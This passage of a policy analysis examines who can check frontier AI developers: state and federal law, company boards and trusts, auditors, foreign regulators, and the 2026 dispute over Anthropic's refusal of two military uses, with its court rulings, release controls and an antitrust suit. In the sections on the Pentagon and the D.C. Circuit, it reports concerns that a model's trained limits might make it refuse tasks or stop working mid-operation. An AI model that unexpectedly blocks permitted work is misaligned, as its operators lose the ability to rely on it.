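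A state attorney general who hopes to become governor can win publicity by suing an unpopular company. But California collects taxes from many of the leading developers and their well-paid staff, so its officials have a reason to go easy on them. Several states with similar laws are a better check than one, because a company with influence over California's government may have little in Illinois.

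Congress can take away the states' share of power through preemption, overriding state laws with a federal one. The main argument for preemption is that developers usually offer the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the original FRONTIER Act set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. If each of 50 states had only a 2 percent chance of passing a seriously mistaken law, the chance that at least one would pass one is about 64 percent. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger, since a company can stay out of a small state whose law it finds unacceptable, though it can hardly stay out of California.

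Opponents of preemption fear that weaker or unenforced federal laws would replace existing state laws. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. *Slaughter* strengthens their case, because if Congress preempts the states and a president then tells the federal regulator to do nothing, no other American regulator can step in.

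Support for preempting state AI laws has fallen quickly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump still ordered the Justice Department that December to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a more limited attempt by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its ban targeted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. By December 2026 none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable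 shift in what's politically acceptable".

### Company boards, and five days at OpenAI

AI companies hold their models' weights, so a body inside a company could stop a dangerous use sooner than any government. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some authority to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of profit. The best evidence of how such a body behaves under pressure comes from OpenAI in November 2023.

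A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI's business. The board's duty was to the organisation's mission, and it could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the following Wednesday Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board.

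The four directors who removed OpenAI's chief executive had every legal power they needed. Their seats were secure, the three who did not work for OpenAI held no shares in it, and at least some of the four evidently had the motive. But their decision worked only if the employees stayed, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. People who refuse orders in a ministry or an army can restrain the person at the top, whereas OpenAI's employees blocked the board's attempt to restrain the chief executive. The board also failed to show outsiders a clear breach, so a customer or an official who might have supported it could not judge whether it was right.

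The episode doesn't prove that the directors were right to dismiss Altman, and a board that could ignore all its employees would also be dangerous. But the directors lacked the power to enforce their decision. Controlling the keys to the model weights might have helped, because Altman and his staff could not have taken the models to Microsoft without them, but even that is doubtful because Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology.

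OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, which on paper gives it a veto. But at the time of the change, every foundation director except the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, much as members of the same nobility filled the separate bodies of Montesquieu's Venice. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, so a decision that hurt the company would also cut the money available for its charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained safety commitments before accepting the plan, may prove a stronger check on the company than the foundation.

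Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. They are more independent than OpenAI's foundation, because the company's success does not make them richer. Their power is less direct, because they can elect directors but cannot veto a model themselves. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

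Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Its share price will now react within minutes to any quarrel between trustees and managers, and many employees hold shares, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The listing may also help the trust's purpose by making it easier for shareholders to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose. To sue directors for failing to do so, shareholders in an unlisted company must own at least 2 percent of it, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A pension fund worried about safety could easily hold that much, but so could a hedge fund that thinks the company is too cautious.

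No trust or foundation can do much about a demand from the government. Trustees can replace a director who gives in, but by then the government may already have what it wanted. A company's ability to refuse depends more on the courts and on how badly the government needs the company's product.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Private auditors could supply some of the expertise that CAISI lacks. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on them, and a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world results.

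Competition helps only if the auditors compete to be accurate, and a company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to find a lenient one. Suppose each of five auditors independently has an 80 percent chance of failing a dangerous model. If the government assigns one of them, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the company can try each in turn until one passes the model, the chance rises to about 67 percent. This is parallel authority again, because any one auditor's approval is enough, and adding more auditors raises the chance further.

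In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same method could be used to audit AI models, although a model's hidden tendencies are harder to measure than smoke.

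The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government testing service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It would certainly be more independent of the companies, but after *Slaughter* it would be less independent of the president, so there is a case for using both and publishing their results side by side. If a model passed the government's test and failed the private one, Congress and the public would at least know to ask why the results differed.

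### Regulators abroad

Foreign officials do not depend on an American president for their jobs, and some have more legal power over models than any American state does. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute has considerable expertise but needs developers' cooperation to test their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which would make it easier for regulators in different countries to compare what a company tells each of them.

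However, a foreign regulator cannot stop an American company from using a model at home, or the American government from using it anywhere. It can only make the company choose between following its rules and leaving its market. The Netherlands has more direct power over compute, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips and needs government permission to export them. If the Dutch government refused permission, it could slow the supply of new chips within a few years, but it would not stop the chips already running.

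## Conflicts over frontier AI in 2026 as tests of the design

No country has a compute authority, a custodian and a release board of the kind described above, so in 2026 American companies, officials, judges and legislators fought over frontier AI with the powers they already had. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its model for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. The government also began to decide when companies could release new models. In September, some chatbot customers sued the leading developers, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

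### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

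In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. For example, agencies have long bought commercial data on people's movements, and a model could read all of it, while a human analyst has time for only a few files.

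On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

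Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. They relied on a memo that called the company an unacceptable threat, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. In a 4 March email to Amodei about the latest contract wording, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

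### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes rules for those forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A person can accept this objection without approving of Hegseth. A supplier with different politics might forbid the army to use its model to defend an ally, and citizens could not vote that supplier out.

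Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, company executives would have made decisions about individual military operations, which is much harder to defend than a general limit in a contract. In January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and the Pentagon began to worry that Claude might stop working during an operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

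Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to take command. Anthropic also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down the model once it was in use. Its two limits were therefore only promises in a contract.

The democratic argument is a good reason not to leave the final decision to a company. But it supports giving that decision to Congress at least as much as to a defence secretary, because Congress could write rules for both uses and let voters judge them. Under "all lawful uses", the executive's own lawyers would usually decide what counted as lawful, and citizens seldom learn enough about secret operations to challenge them.

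### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth's two designations rested on laws with similar wording and different scope.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
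| Result so far | Lin set the designation aside | The appeals court upheld it by 2 to 1 |

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. A week later the agency that buys software for much of the government made Claude available again, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Government lawyers conceded in court that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other customers, although Hegseth's post had said the opposite.

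In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, since nothing suggested that it would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

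Lin also relied on what she called the "institutional checks and balances" in the statute and the Pentagon's regulations. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain the decision to committees of Congress. The regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. Michael represented one side of the dispute he was judging, which violated the old maxim that no one should be the judge in their own cause. The letters to Congress did not describe any less intrusive measures, and Congress did not ask for more information.

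The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic trains limits into each version of Claude, and those limits had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. On this reading, the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

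The two courts drew different conclusions from the same history. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, so its refusal of the contract term must have caused the designation. Lin observed that Anthropic's restrictions had also gone unpunished for two years, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the quarrel became public. Katsas's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a poor explanation of why Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. His court, however, upheld a different measure, not that boycott.

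Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" had to be read alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and so meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which would not cover a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Pentagon can now use the law to force terms on its suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

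Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand. Hegseth had two legal powers and needed only one to hold up in court to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The checks that Congress wrote into section 3252 did little good once he could rely on section 4713. But Lin's ruling still prevented the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

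On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

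### What the other suppliers did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

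The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. It had planned to finish phasing it out by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, including one that sorts intelligence (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC).

The Pentagon therefore lost about seven months of work to Anthropic's refusal, but it still had a frontier model. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has used a rival's model for either purpose that Anthropic refused. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept working with the Pentagon.

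Suppose four suppliers hold parallel authority, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing an abusive request. All four refuse about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose the government punishes the first to refuse, and fear lowers each of the other three's chance of refusing to 20 percent. The chance that all four refuse falls to 0.4 percent. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement describes this effect of punishment on the remaining suppliers.

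The same competition also answers much of the democratic objection, because a company can't veto the military's decisions while the military can buy a comparable model elsewhere. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have protected against abuse much more effectively, but Hegseth's case against it would also have been much stronger.

### The voluntary framework and the export controls

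In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their best models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) puts the early access at up to 30 days. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both, and they returned on 1 July.

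The order gave the department no power to stop a release, so the department relied on its power over exports. American export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad or to foreigners in the United States. An export rule does not forbid Americans to use a model. But a company that serves the public online can't easily exclude every foreign user, so the simplest way to comply may be to withdraw the model from everyone.

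The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. A developer could similarly argue that a power over exports does not include a power to decide what Americans may use. It would have a harder time in court than the importers did, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

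OpenAI was next. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Analysts call this de facto licensing because a company shows officials its model and waits for their approval, having seen what can happen to a competitor. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every later developer. Such a threat could plausibly explain why OpenAI agreed, but that is an inference about its motives. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it thought a gradual release was safer. The government has also visibly used force against only one company's models.

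The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It objects mainly to the lack of public rules. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release details in November, according to The Information. With the rules unpublished, officials could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, which might never find out. If the standard were public, a company that met it but did not get permission could at least show a court the rule.

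Neither Congress nor the courts had much effect on these decisions. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. Members also proposed bills to create a legal power to block models, but none had become law by December. No court seems to have ruled on the export controls during the 19 days the models were unavailable. Even Lin, who acted quickly, took 17 days to issue her first injunction. A short restriction can let a competitor launch first before any judge has considered the restriction.

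The think tank would add disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under *INS v. Chadha*, an override would have to be a new law, which the president could veto. A better rule would make each restriction expire after a few weeks unless a court extended it, because the government would then have to give its reasons to someone outside the executive.

Authority over release now works differently from authority over military supply. The developer can decline to release a model, and in practice the executive can hold it back, so they share authority. This protects the public better against a reckless company. It also lets a president block a safe model from a company he dislikes, and customers can't avoid this by switching suppliers if the same officials control every American release.

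### When rivals agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

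The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors do not break it merely by behaving alike, so the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed. Public speeches are fairly weak evidence of that, because several executives can favour a slowdown without promising one another anything. But an executive can use a speech to let rivals know that his company will hold back if they do.

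A good purpose would not necessarily make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and competitors could not decide for themselves that competition was too dangerous.

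Suppose four companies each have a new model ready and agree to wait three months. If the models could help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, the delay gives the hospitals time to repair them. It also lets each company avoid cutting its prices when the others release their models. Outsiders cannot tell from the delay which result the executives wanted, and they may have wanted both.

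The terms of an agreement are better evidence of why the companies made it than its stated purpose. If they promise to hold back any model that fails a published security test and to release it once it passes, the delay depends on the danger, which isn't true if they promise to release nothing before spring. Even a test can hide collusion, for example when the largest companies design one that a new competitor can't afford to run.

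Such agreements would solve the problem that defeated Anthropic's refusal, which was that the Pentagon could turn to a comparable American model. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had promised in February to refuse the same two uses, the suppliers would have held joint authority. But an antitrust lawyer might well have called such a pact a group boycott, and citizens would have had more reason to worry that four companies were deciding what their military could do.

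Amodei's waiver would let the government examine an agreement before it took effect. But the officials who granted it would answer to the president, who could favour companies that had pleased him. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice, because regulators could tell companies that sharing test results is acceptable, and courts could still punish an agreement on prices or release dates.

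### Scoring the three episodes

The four conditions drawn from Federalist 51 apply to everyone who might have acted as a check in these disputes.

| Possible check | Independence | Means | Motive | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on military use | Strong: officials can't replace its managers | Weak: it can withhold only its own model | Strong: its reputation and stated purpose | Weak: the Pentagon had other suppliers and could punish it |
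| Judges, on the blacklisting | Strong: permanent tenure | Fair: they can cancel a penalty but can't make the Pentagon buy | Mixed: some defer heavily on national security | Mixed: Hegseth lost under one law and won under another |
| Developers, on release controls | Weak: they need the same officials' goodwill next time | Weak: a lawsuit may take longer than the restriction | Mixed: delay loses sales, but defiance may lose more | Weak: officials can hold back every new model |
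| Congress, on release controls | Strong: separate elections | Strong: hearings and control of funding | Weak: the president's party held both houses | Mixed: it can refuse money, but he can veto its laws |
| Rival companies, on one another's releases | Strong until they make an agreement | Weak alone, strong together | Mixed: safety and profit can both favour delay | Possibly excessive: customers may have nowhere else to go |

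The Constitution helped Anthropic most through the courts. Trump and Hegseth could not dismiss Lin, and agencies obeyed her injunction. The appointing president's party predicts the judges' rulings fairly well, since Biden appointed Lin, Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Henderson was also a Republican appointee. Anthropic won its claims based on free speech, fair procedure and the limits Congress had written into a statute. It lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers because Lin found the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority.

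Anthropic could afford to use those rights because it was rich. It estimated that the government's measures could cut its revenue from military contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company that depended on defence contracts would have had the same rights but would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms or run out of money before August.

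Anthropic also had a product that the government wanted. In April, while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude the company, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. No rule required the government to work with Anthropic, and the company would lose its advantage as soon as a competitor offered something better.

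Publicity both helped and hurt Anthropic. Retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting the company, but according to Lin, the government punished it largely because it had argued in public. In the dispute over releases, the public learned from OpenAI's announcement that the government had asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6. A developer that feared the same treatment as Anthropic might have delayed its model without giving a reason.
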